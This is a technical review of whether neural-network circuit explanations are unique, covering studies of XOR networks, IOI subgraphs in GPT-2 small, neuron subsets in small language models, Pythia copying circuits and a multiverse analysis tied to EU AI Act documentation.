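Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and only 18 connections, so a computer can test every possible circuit:

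1. Keep some neurons and connections, remove the others, and run what remains as a separate network.
2. If it gets every validation input right, count it as a perfect circuit.
3. In each perfect circuit, go through the neurons layer by layer and list every logic gate that fits each neuron's activations.

They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

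A circuit can have so many readings because the third step turns every activation into a 0 or a 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if everything above 0.25 counts as 1, but AND if the threshold is 0.75. Each choice affects which gates fit in the next layer, so the number of possible readings multiplies with each layer.

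These two readings hardly conflict, since the neuron counts inputs and both gates are rough descriptions of that. The 85 circuits may also differ less than their number suggests. A perfect circuit doesn't have to be minimal, so if a connection makes no difference, adding it to any perfect circuit that lacks it gives another perfect circuit.

Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for parts of the network that might run it. They take the value of an intermediate step from a run on one input and copy it into a run on another, in both the algorithm and the network, then check whether the two outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 ways to map one or the other onto it that passed every check, including some for each algorithm.

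For another XOR network, they list the placements in full, and four of 56 possible formulas fit. In the simplest, one neuron stands for "not both" and either of two other neurons can stand for "at least one". A second formula uses the same neurons for "both" and "neither", which are the same signals with 0 and 1 swapped. Some of the alternatives therefore describe the same computation. The two interchangeable neurons, however, leave a real ambiguity about which one represents "at least one".

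The number of explanations grows quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The counts of circuit readings are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

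Small networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, at least up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, although each circuit had more possible interpretations. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so the toy results don't predict how many circuits to expect in a language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models has to show why.

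Their own larger example is a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, which have the same small hidden layers as the XOR network, and found 3,209 that work. Each also works when combined with the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least 3,209 working circuits. However, these circuits differ only within a part of the network that has 21 connections.

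### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has too many edges to enumerate its circuits, so Chen and colleagues searched for conflicting ones by training masks. They look for what they call a sheaf, a subgraph that can do the task on its own when every other edge carries zeros. The optimiser minimises the usual objective for learned masks with two extra terms:

(task loss) + λ₁ · (average mask value) + λ₂ · (completeness loss) + λ₃ · (1/N) Σ m over edges of earlier subgraphs

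where m is an edge's mask value and N is the number of edges in the model. The completeness loss is meant to leave nothing essential outside the subgraph, and the last term makes it costly to reuse an edge.

On IOI, this search produced the two subgraphs that each solve every prompt but share only 96 edges. On eight other datasets, it found pairs with an index of 0.05 to 0.11, and every subgraph in those pairs was at least 91% accurate.

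Much of the difference between the two IOI subgraphs comes from the penalty on overlap. Chen and colleagues also ran two series of 20 searches, one with the penalty and one in which only the random seed changed. We can calculate how many edges the first two subgraphs of each series share from the totals they report.

| Pair of IOI subgraphs | Edges | Shared | Jaccard | Jaccard by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
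| Different seeds, no penalty | 897 and 971 | 292 | 0.185 | 0.015 |
| First two in the series with the penalty | 918 and 949 | 213 | 0.129 | 0.015 |
| Main reported pair, with the penalty | 1,158 and 1,289 | 96 | 0.041 | 0.019 |

Without added constraints, the search reuses almost a third of its edges. The main reported pair therefore shows how different two working subgraphs can be, but gives little evidence of how different they usually are.

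The two subgraphs also look more alike when researchers rank heads and MLP blocks instead of edges. Each subgraph uses about 70% of these components, and the two sets have a Jaccard index of 0.64, compared with about 0.54 for random sets of that size. The two subgraphs mostly connect the same components in different ways.

### Is there a common core?

Over the 20 searches, the part common to all the subgraphs shrank to 20 edges without the penalty and to 11 with it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core. But the common part of a collection of sets can only stay the same or shrink as more sets join it, and three other facts suggest that there is a core:

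- Twenty random subgraphs of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. Together they would cover more than 14,000 edges, about twice as many as the 6,560 and 7,382 that the two series actually covered.
- In the series with the penalty, the common part reached 11 edges with the 16th subgraph and lost none to the last four.
- Those 11 edges alone, with everything else at zero, solved more than 90% of the prompts.

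Every subgraph in that series therefore contains the same tiny circuit, which accounts for most of the accuracy. The remaining 900 or so edges add less than ten points.

When Chen and colleagues removed the first subgraph of the main pair from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between the two names. This is odd because the second subgraph solves every prompt by itself, and 1,193 of its 1,289 edges were still in place. Either both subgraphs depend on a common core within the 96 edges they share, or the other 30,000 edges interfere with the second subgraph.

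The evidence mainly supports the explanation based on shared edges. Removing three core edges from the subgraphs found with the penalty lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. Interference may also contribute, because removing the same edges from the full model left it with 31.2% accuracy, so the rest of the model favours the wrong name. Running the second subgraph without the 96 shared edges would show how much each explanation accounts for.

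The completeness loss may itself push the subgraphs towards a shared core, because it favours subgraphs whose removal makes the rest of the model fail at the task. If two subgraphs had no edge in common, removing the first would leave the second intact, so the rest of the model would still contain a circuit that can do the task.

### A circuit of three edges

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 common edges for the smallest circuit that still works and found a chain of three. The first edge carries the input to the first MLP block, the second carries that block's output to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and the third carries the head's output to the final vector. This chain alone solves 86.7% of the IOI prompts.

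Its wiring suggests how. The head's query and key inputs receive only zeros, so it attends equally to every token, including "John" twice and "Mary" once. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, this head is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. If it does the same here, it lowers the score of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary", leaving "Mary", the correct name, with the higher score.

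If this account is correct, the three-edge circuit solves the task in a way that the intact model does not. Normally the head attends mainly to "Mary" and makes the right answer less likely. When nearly everything else is set to zero, the same head can produce the right answer by counting names. An optimiser free to choose any subset of the 32,491 edges can evidently build a working circuit from parts that do something else in the full model.

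Chen and colleagues use the chain to argue that no edge is indispensable. The full model still solves at least 99.8% of the prompts after removing any one of the three edges, but only about 31% after removing any two. Cutting one edge of a chain already stops the signal, so cutting a second should change little. The large drop must come from some other effect of these edges, and it remains unexplained.

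The three edges are harder to replace as a group. When Chen and colleagues banned all three, the search found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% on the usual mixture of prompts. It did find good circuits when all the prompts had the same name order, but these prompts are easier. If every prompt begins "When Mary and John" and continues with "John", the answer is always the first name, so a circuit can produce it without detecting that a name occurs twice.

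### How much depends on zeros?

Chen and colleagues describe the alternative subgraphs as present and active when the model runs normally. Running a subgraph with the rest of the model set to zero shows that it can do the task, but not that the intact model relies on it.

Their tests of two other search methods indicate how much the zeros matter. They ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer. They also ran Edge Pruning, a learned-mask method, with different seeds. The table gives the number of edges that appeared in every IOI circuit and the number that appeared in at least one.

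| Method | Removed edges carry | Target | In all circuits | In any circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Values from another prompt | Whole output distribution | 174 | 608 | 0.29 |
| ACDC | Zeros | Whole output distribution | 302 | 6,951 | 0.04 |
| Edge Pruning | Values from another prompt | Whole output distribution | 226 | 787 | 0.29 |
| Edge Pruning | Values from another prompt | Right name only | 35 | 644 | 0.05 |

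Zero ablation makes ACDC's circuits much less alike, which supports the suspicion that it lets a search assemble circuits the model doesn't normally use. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Edge Pruning never used zero ablation here, and its circuits differed almost as much when they only had to favour the right name. The least similar pair had a similarity index of 0.064, still more than ten times the chance level for circuits of about 320 edges.

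A loose target lets a search settle on different circuits, much as zeros do. If a circuit only has to choose correctly between two names, its output has to meet one constraint per prompt, whereas matching the full distribution constrains the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why low-overlap circuits should exist. It assumes that there are two sets of edges with little overlap whose contributions to the output nearly match on every prompt. If both sets also produce logits close enough to the full model's, they give the same answers as the full model. The theorem is true, but it assumes that such sets exist, which is most of what it was meant to explain.

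The argument that two such sets exist is a counting argument:

1. Treat each edge's effect on the output as a fixed list of numbers, one or more per prompt, and assume that the effects of several edges add up.
2. Divide the range of each number into intervals of width δ. Every subset of edges then falls into one bin, a combination of intervals.
3. If there are more subsets than bins, two subsets must fall into the same bin, so their total effects differ by at most δ on every prompt.
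4. If a bin contains more subsets than could overlap heavily with any one of them, it must contain two with low overlap.

The number of bins grows exponentially with the number of prompts, and Chen and colleagues don't check whether the condition in step 4 holds for a real model. A rough calculation for GPT-2 suggests that it doesn't. Among subsets of 1,158 edges, only about one in 10¹² has an overlap index above 0.041 with a given subset. With more than about 10¹² bins, the counting argument can't rule out that all the subsets in a bin overlap heavily. Even with one number per prompt and only two intervals per number, 40 prompts give that many bins. The researchers used many more prompts, and intervals narrow enough to protect the right answer would increase the number of bins further.

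The calculation shows only that counting doesn't guarantee low-overlap pairs, so they may still exist. Even a guaranteed pair might be useless, because two subsets in the same bin match each other but may not match the full model. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the circuits stay close to the full model. It also assumes that effects are additive, which is doubtful when 96% of the edges carry zeros. The case for many circuits therefore depends on the searches.

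### Every subset of twelve neurons

Searches through a whole model can miss circuits, but researchers can test a small group of components exhaustively. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether different neurons could produce it.

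Each question takes two steps to answer. For "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons with large effects and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. He replaced the activations of the neurons in each subset at the last token with those from a question about the first step only, to which the answer in this example is "Simba". A subset flips the answer if replacing its activations makes the logit for "Simba" higher than the logit for "Scar".

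The tests covered 32 combinations of question and model, using versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Replacing all 12 neurons flipped the answer in 28 of them, and replacing 12 random neurons never did. The smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer.

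Such alternatives were common when the model was unsure. The margin here is the normal difference between the two logits.

| Margin | Cases | With two separate subsets that flip the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 or more | 13 | 4 |

If the cases were independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But several questions appear once for each model, and Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results, so the real evidence is weaker.

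The pattern could also follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. The neurons work the same way in both cases. In these models, the neurons' effects do roughly add up, and a sum of single-neuron effects explains 84 to 90% of the variation between subsets. The number of alternatives therefore depends heavily on how far the model is from changing its answer, and may be weak evidence of how it reaches that answer.

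Different subsets of neurons can each produce much of the same effect, even when the neurons seem irrelevant to the content of a question. In one test, Qwen3-0.6B had to choose between two cities as a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin between the two answers by 27%. For eight of the ten questions, zeroing either of two separate subsets of these neurons produced at least half of that effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals barely changed the margin. The neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any such question.

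An alternative circuit could exist even when the test finds none, because the test covers only the 12 selected neurons. In nine of the 13 confident cases, any two subsets of these neurons that flipped the answer shared at least one neuron, but neurons outside the 12 might have flipped it too. The selection also favours neurons with strong individual effects, so it could miss some that matter only in combination.

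### A search for backup circuits that found none

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for alternative circuits by deleting a circuit and searching again. They studied how models distinguish living agents from inanimate causes. A model should favour nouns such as "officer" after "The victim was examined by the" and inanimate nouns after "The victim was blinded by the". They scored connections with integrated gradients in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

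The circuits contained about 2% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Repeating the search with other prompts gave nearly the same circuits, with Jaccard indices of 0.8 to 1. When Punzo and colleagues removed a circuit and repeated the search on the rest of the model, the best new circuit had a faithfulness below 0.001 in all four models. The new search still failed when they removed only the 20 highest-ranked connections.

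| Model | Faithfulness of the whole model without the top 20 | Best new circuit without the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The results in the first column largely explain those in the second. Without the 20 connections, the whole remaining model could no longer make the distinction, so a circuit chosen from it could hardly do much better. Removing other sets of 20 highly ranked connections did far less damage and always left a faithfulness of at least 0.58.

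The top connections may be so important because they carry the verb into the model. The link from the input to the first MLP block received one of the highest scores in every model. If that link carries the wrong verb, every later component that depends on the block receives misleading information. A model could therefore have several ways of deciding between "officer" and "storm" and still lose all of them at once. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every form of distributed redundancy.

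The search method also makes alternatives harder to find because it scores connections one at a time and keeps the highest-scoring ones, whereas a learned mask can find connections that work only in combination. A fairer test would keep the connections that bring in the verb and ban or penalise only the later ones.

The results for animacy and IOI partly agree, because in both tasks the searches needed a few particular connections. For IOI, the other connections could be chosen in many different ways. When Chen and colleagues penalised shared edges but still allowed them, they found very different IOI subgraphs. When they banned the three core edges outright, the search failed on the full mixture of IOI prompts, just as it did for animacy.

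### Stricter criteria, smaller circuits or a set of explanations

One response to non-identifiability is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest using criteria from the theory of causal abstraction, which require an explanation to account for all of the model's internal states and justify any omissions. The Edge Pruning results show that a stricter criterion can help. Requiring circuits to match the whole output distribution raised the ratio of common edges from 0.05 to 0.29. However, on a task with Python documentation, the same change doubled the average number of edges to about 3,400 and lowered accuracy from 99.75% to 88.25%.

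Stricter criteria are most useful for ruling out circuits that only work in artificial conditions. We shouldn't expect them to rule out either a or b in min(1, a + b), because that model really does contain two components that are each sufficient. A complete explanation would include both components and the fact that either is enough.

Another response is to choose the smallest circuit. Some benchmarks already reward circuits that do a task with fewer components. In the XOR experiments, sparsity didn't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different one. A more serious objection is that the three-edge IOI circuit, by far the smallest in the study, probably works in a way the intact model does not. Preferring small circuits could therefore lead researchers away from the mechanism they want to understand.

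A third possibility is to accept several explanations. Chen and colleagues still consider each circuit meaningful, but as one of many possible circuits for a task rather than its only mechanism. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic version of this view, in which an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. They cite a dispute about interventions that may activate normally dormant pathways. Critics said that the resulting explanations misrepresent the model, and defenders replied that the explanations still help people predict and control its behaviour.

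One working circuit may be enough to show that a model contains the information needed for a task, but to remove a behaviour, a researcher has to disable every circuit that can produce it. For example, if the output is min(1, a + b) and a and b are both 1, ablating a alone leaves the output at 1.

It may also be that no set of criteria will ever leave just one explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make identical predictions. Circuits are usually easier to tell apart than these formulations, because if one explanation depends on an edge and another doesn't, they predict different results for ablating that edge in the intact model.

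## Do circuits with different parts compute the same thing?

Two circuits can share few edges and still solve a task in the same way. In one, a head might send its signal straight to the output, while in the other the signal passes through an MLP block that barely changes it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes circuits from their interpretations. It defines when two interpretations are equivalent and proves that similarity between internal representations can describe this equivalence.

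Two other 2026 studies looked for such equivalence in language models and disagreed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that circuits with different edges carry out the same computation. A single-author preprint on GPT-2 small concludes that circuits found with different settings differ in behaviour as well as in edges. Unlike Chen and colleagues, who penalised shared edges, neither study made its circuits differ on purpose.

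### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses a task with only one obvious solution. A prompt consists of five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, ranging from rare to common in the model's training text. A fifth condition mixes the bands. The copying rule is the same in all five conditions.

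The researchers matched the bands for word length and generated three datasets per condition. They ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and got 75 circuits. The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits from different datasets within the same band and between circuits from different bands.

| Model | Same band | Different bands |
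|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The band has a small but statistically reliable effect in every model. In the largest model, two circuits share about 56% of their edges if they come from the same band and about 54% if they don't, so most of the disagreement is already present between circuits from the same band.

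Many of the edges that ACDC selects under some conditions but not others are probably close to its cut-off. The researchers ranked all edges again by integrated gradients and set a threshold that would keep as many edges as the ACDC circuit has. Of the edges that ACDC had selected under only one condition, 59 to 84% ranked below this threshold, compared with 20 to 32% of the edges it had selected under all five.

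### Do the circuits work on each other's prompts?

On average, a circuit works almost as well on other bands as on its own. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits got 88% of their own band's prompts right and 86% of prompts from other bands. A strict core, made up of the edges found in all five conditions, was much less accurate than the full circuits, and in Pythia-1.4B it kept only 14% of their accuracy. A core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions was about as accurate as the full circuits in the four larger models. It closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuits.

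The researchers also tested whether the edges specific to one band help only with that band. They added those edges to the strict core and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the band the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others. If the edges did something specific to rare words, for example, they should have helped much less with common ones.

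This test provides little evidence about the edges that only one band uses. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in a single condition, and reports elsewhere that such edges add almost nothing. Yet the gain of 75.6 points is the whole difference between the strict core and the full circuit, and the same is true in the other four models. The test must therefore have added nearly everything outside the strict core, including edges that two, three or four conditions share, which are unlikely to help only one band. The result still shows that whole circuits transfer well.

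Averaging over all bands also hides a difference in direction. The table compares circuits from the two rarer bands with circuits from the two more common ones. It shows how many percentage points less accurate they are than circuits found on the test prompts' own band, calculated from the paper's reported accuracies.

| Model | Rare-word circuits on common words | Common-word circuits on rare words |
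|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 5 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M | 2 | 4 |
| Pythia-410M | 0 | 4 |
| Pythia-1B | 1 | 9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | −1 | 11 |

In the largest model, circuits found on common words score 11 points lower on rare words, while circuits found on rare words show no drop on common ones. The researchers attribute this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits in that model have about 20% more edges and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. According to Rai and colleagues, such one-way transfer between prompt variants could mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two are distinct but overlap. Comparing circuits of equal size would help show whether the model needs extra edges for rare words or ACDC just keeps more of them.

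A smaller test on subject–verb agreement supports the explanation based on size, because the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The circuits again transferred well. After correction for multiple tests, Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points.

### How small a difference could the test detect?

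With 15 comparisons per model, the transfer test has an 80% chance of detecting an average own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are approximate because the comparisons reuse the same circuits and datasets. The test could easily miss a smaller advantage, or a large effect in one direction that shrinks when averaged with the other comparisons.

The test found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was significant in all five models. The researchers consider it an artefact of filling the gaps in a circuit with values from corrupted prompts, since it disappeared when they used zeros. But in the three largest models, circuits with zeros in the gaps hardly worked. The added edges raised their accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so an advantage could hardly have shown up on any band.

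Replacing the removed parts with average values is a better check because the circuits still work. The advantage on a circuit's own band was then 6.8 points in Pythia-410M, 6.9 in Pythia-1B and 4.8 in Pythia-1.4B. These differences are two to four times as large as the original ones, but they weren't statistically significant because the measurements were noisier. The evidence rules out a large average difference between bands, but the case for no difference is weaker than the paper suggests.

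### Swapping activations between bands

The interchange test doesn't use circuits at all. Suppose the right answer to a prompt with common words is "house", and the right answer to a prompt with rare words is "trellis". The researchers

1. run the model on the first prompt and record the residual stream at the last token after a certain layer;
2. run the model on the second prompt, but overwrite its residual stream at the same place with the recorded vector;
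3. count a success if the model now answers "house".

In the four larger models, this worked in at least 94% of cases for every pair of bands. The success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was late in every model and the last layer in three of the five. By then the vector at the last token largely contains the finished answer, so copying it transfers "house" however the model arrived at it. The test therefore shows that the model represents its answer in the same form for rare and common words, but two different mechanisms could still have produced that answer in earlier layers.

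The model processes rare words somewhat differently from common ones. The researchers decoded a prediction from the residual stream after each layer and noted when it settled on the model's final prediction. This happened 61 to 72% of the way through the model for common words and 78 to 90% for rare words. The extracted circuits had the same delay, so it isn't a by-product of extraction, but its cause is unknown.

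### A task with two known mechanisms

A negative result is more convincing if the same procedure finds a difference where one exists. The researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. Under the other, it had to ignore everything after the first token except a query word, and look up the answer in a table it had memorised during training.

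Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying and ablating MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules relied on different components. The researchers then extracted circuits from these six models as before.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Accuracy of one circuit on the other's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different datasets | 0.789 | about 100% |
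| Different rules | 0.211 | 57.7% |

The answers were scored against the other rule's answer, so guessing would give 50%. Components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect two separate mechanisms, at least when one relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks. Rare and common words might differ in a subtler way that this control doesn't test for, such as two heads in the same layer sharing the work unequally.

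### Keeping all of a component's outgoing edges

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also compares two ways of running a circuit. Suppose a circuit contains the edge from head 3 to head 9, but not head 3's edges to 40 other components. An edge-level test lets head 3 send its clean output only to head 9. A source-level test keeps all 41 of head 3's edges, because head 3 is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

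The strict core scored much higher in the source-level test than in the edge-level test. Its accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97% in Pythia-1.4B, and by 22 points in Pythia-70M. The strict core in the largest model has only 350 of about 80,600 edges, but those edges start from many components. The source-level test restores everything these components send out, which is much of the model.

A source-level test could therefore make two quite different lists of edges look equally good, because it hardly tests the lists. But the 85-point figure applies only to the strict core. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already reached 88% in the edge-level test, so a more permissive test could add at most 12 points.

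### 15,840 ways to find one circuit

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changes the words in the prompts and mostly keeps the method fixed. The preprint on GPT-2 small does roughly the opposite, using what social scientists call multiverse analysis. Its premise is that researchers make many choices with several defensible options, and should report the results of all the options. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, warn that a single analysis leaves the results of the other options unreported. A single analysis also hides a multiple-testing problem, because at each choice the researcher could have run other tests but didn't.

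The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation on how a system reaches its decisions, and circuits are an obvious source of evidence. The preprint therefore examines whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would file the same statement.

The researcher chose seven settings that analysts must decide on, including the output measure and the random seed, and took every option from a published implementation. The plan, which was public before the main runs began, contained 15,840 combinations for the IOI task. A rule set in advance discarded 52.3% of them, which left 7,561. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and location in the network. One of the software's seven objectives for finding circuits didn't run on the software's own standard task.

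Two randomly chosen combinations of the seven settings led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement came from 41.1% of combinations. Fixing the output measure reduced disagreement more than fixing any other setting, but only to 59.4%.

### How much of the disagreement is about size?

The size of a circuit mattered more than any of the seven settings. Size followed from a rule for choosing the cut-off, so it wasn't one of those settings. When the statement no longer mentioned size and the researcher compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.1%.

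The table breaks this down. It also gives the disagreement between random circuits of the same size.

| Edges | Circuits | Different statements, found circuits | Different statements, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
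| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

These counts imply that the two circuits are the same size in only about 21% of all pairs. Since 27% of those pairs disagree, they contribute about 6 of the 73 percentage points. More than 90% of the disagreement therefore comes from pairs whose circuits differ in size. Two analysts who report circuits of ten and 10,000 edges disagree about size regardless of what the model does.

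The 27% figure is an average of two extremes. A third of the circuits have ten edges, and they account for 87% of the disagreement between circuits of equal size. Another third have 5,000 or 10,000 edges and never disagree. At sizes in between, disagreement is often close to its maximum. Most sizes produced only three different statements, so at most two thirds of pairs can disagree.

Up to 200 edges, found circuits agree with each other more often than random ones do, so the search does narrow down where the circuit lies. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits agree more often, because a large random sample of edges is spread over the model in nearly the same way every time and so always leads to the same statement. Perfect agreement between random circuits isn't evidence of a mechanism, and agreement between found circuits with 5,000 edges or more may not be either.

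Differences in size also explain part of the low overlap between circuits. The preprint reports a median Jaccard index of 0.04 and calls the circuits nearly disjoint. But if one circuit has ten edges and the other 10,000, their index can't exceed 0.001 even if the larger contains the smaller. By the counts in the table, about 47% of pairs differ so much in size that their index can't exceed 0.04. A median near that value would be likely even if every small circuit were part of every larger one. The median for pairs of equal size would be much more informative.

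### Do the circuits fail on the same prompts?

Circuits with different edges could still give the same answers, so the preprint compared which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, meaning that both were right or both were wrong.

Some of that agreement is chance. If two circuits get shares a and b of the prompts right, and their successes are unrelated, they agree on a share

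P_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It has the same formula as the Fleiss' kappa that Prasanna and colleagues used for BERT's heads, except that P_e, the agreement expected by chance, allows the two circuits to have different success rates. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts would agree on 90.5% by chance. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.16.

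Kappa averaged 0.015 for the circuits in the preprint, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is the main argument against all of them being versions of one mechanism, since circuits that do the same thing should succeed and fail on the same prompts. The average includes many tiny circuits with accuracy near 51%, about what guessing between two names would give. Guesses would agree only by chance, so these circuits provide little evidence. But kappa was also between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, although accuracy reached 95%. Taken at face value, these results mean that even large, accurate circuits make their few mistakes on different prompts.

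However, kappa is a poor measure of agreement when accuracy is nearly perfect. If one circuit gets every prompt right and another gets 95% right, they agree on 95% of prompts, which is also the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is then 0, whichever prompts the second circuit gets wrong. An average over many such pairs will be close to 0.

Two circuits with the same mechanism can make different mistakes. When a circuit runs alone, every missing edge carries a value from a corrupted prompt, which adds some interference. Circuits with different missing edges receive different interference, and this can change which borderline prompts they get wrong. Conversely, two quite different mechanisms would have a high kappa if both failed on the same difficult prompts.

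The results of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* show that a low kappa proves little. In its four larger models, circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of prompts, but kappa was near zero for circuits from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for circuits from different bands. Taken at face value, these kappas would mean that rare-word circuits have less in common with each other than with common-word circuits, which would be strange. Agreement was higher on a graded measure. The probabilities that a band's own circuit and a circuit from another band assigned to the right answer had Spearman correlations of 0.37 to 0.77.

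The odd order may arise because circuits from the same band come from different datasets, each with its own test prompts. If the comparison paired the first prompt of one test set with the first prompt of another, kappa would be near zero however similar the circuits were. The preprint adopted the same measures, so it would be worth checking how prompts were paired there too. Without that check, a kappa as low as 0.015 is hard to interpret, particularly for circuits that contain almost a third of GPT-2's edges and would be expected to perform poorly on some of the same prompts.

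### Why the two studies disagree

The studies compare very different collections of circuits.

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Preprint on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Models and tasks | Five Pythia models, two tasks | One model, one task |
| What changes | Word frequency and dataset | Seven analytic settings |
| Main search method | ACDC, one threshold per model | All combinations the software allows |
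| Size of circuits | Similar within each model | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Accuracy of circuits | At least 80% in the four largest models, with one marginal exception | 51 to 95% on average, depending on size |
| Test of function | Accuracy on other bands, swapped activations | Agreement on single prompts |

Circuits that were found by one method at one threshold and keep most of the model's performance are much more likely to work alike than a collection that includes ten-edge circuits. The positive result therefore can't be extended to every circuit an analyst might report. But a circuit that chooses between two names at random doesn't carry out the model's mechanism or any other, so including it doesn't show that the model has several mechanisms.

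*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* included a check with a second method, integrated gradients. The circuits it found had a Jaccard index of 0.28 to 0.60 with the ACDC circuits, and their advantage on their own band was never more than 4.6 points. This makes it less likely that the result depends on ACDC. It doesn't show that an ACDC circuit and an integrated-gradient circuit compute the same thing, because the researchers tested each method's circuits across bands, not against the other method's circuits.

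The studies also judge sameness by different standards. Two circuits can reach the same accuracy on every band and still fail on different prompts, so they can transfer well and have a low kappa. The first study offers reasonable evidence that circuits for copying, when similar in size and accuracy, are interchangeable on average, apart from the loss on rare words. The second shows convincingly that statements derived from circuits depend on analytic choices, but its evidence that the circuits compute different things is much weaker.

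The preprint covers only IOI in GPT-2 small, and larger models might show more or less agreement. Its author has registered a replication on Pythia-160M, with 924 combinations and criteria for a failure to replicate, but had not yet run it when the preprint appeared.

### When is a claim about a circuit fit to file?

The preprint proposes a test for claims that a provider would include in technical documentation under the AI Act:

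1. List the settings and options that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each.
2. Publish a program that turns any circuit into a claim, so that nobody can adjust the wording afterwards.
3. Run all combinations and calculate π\*, the share that leads to the most common claim.
4. Accept the claim at a tolerance α if π\* is at least 1 − α.
5. Report π\*, the disagreement between pairs, how many combinations each option caused to fail, and the results within groups such as circuits of equal size.

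With a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of combinations must lead to the same claim, so two random combinations disagree less than 10% of the time. Only 41.1% of combinations led to the most common IOI claim, so it would need a tolerance of at least 58.9% to pass.

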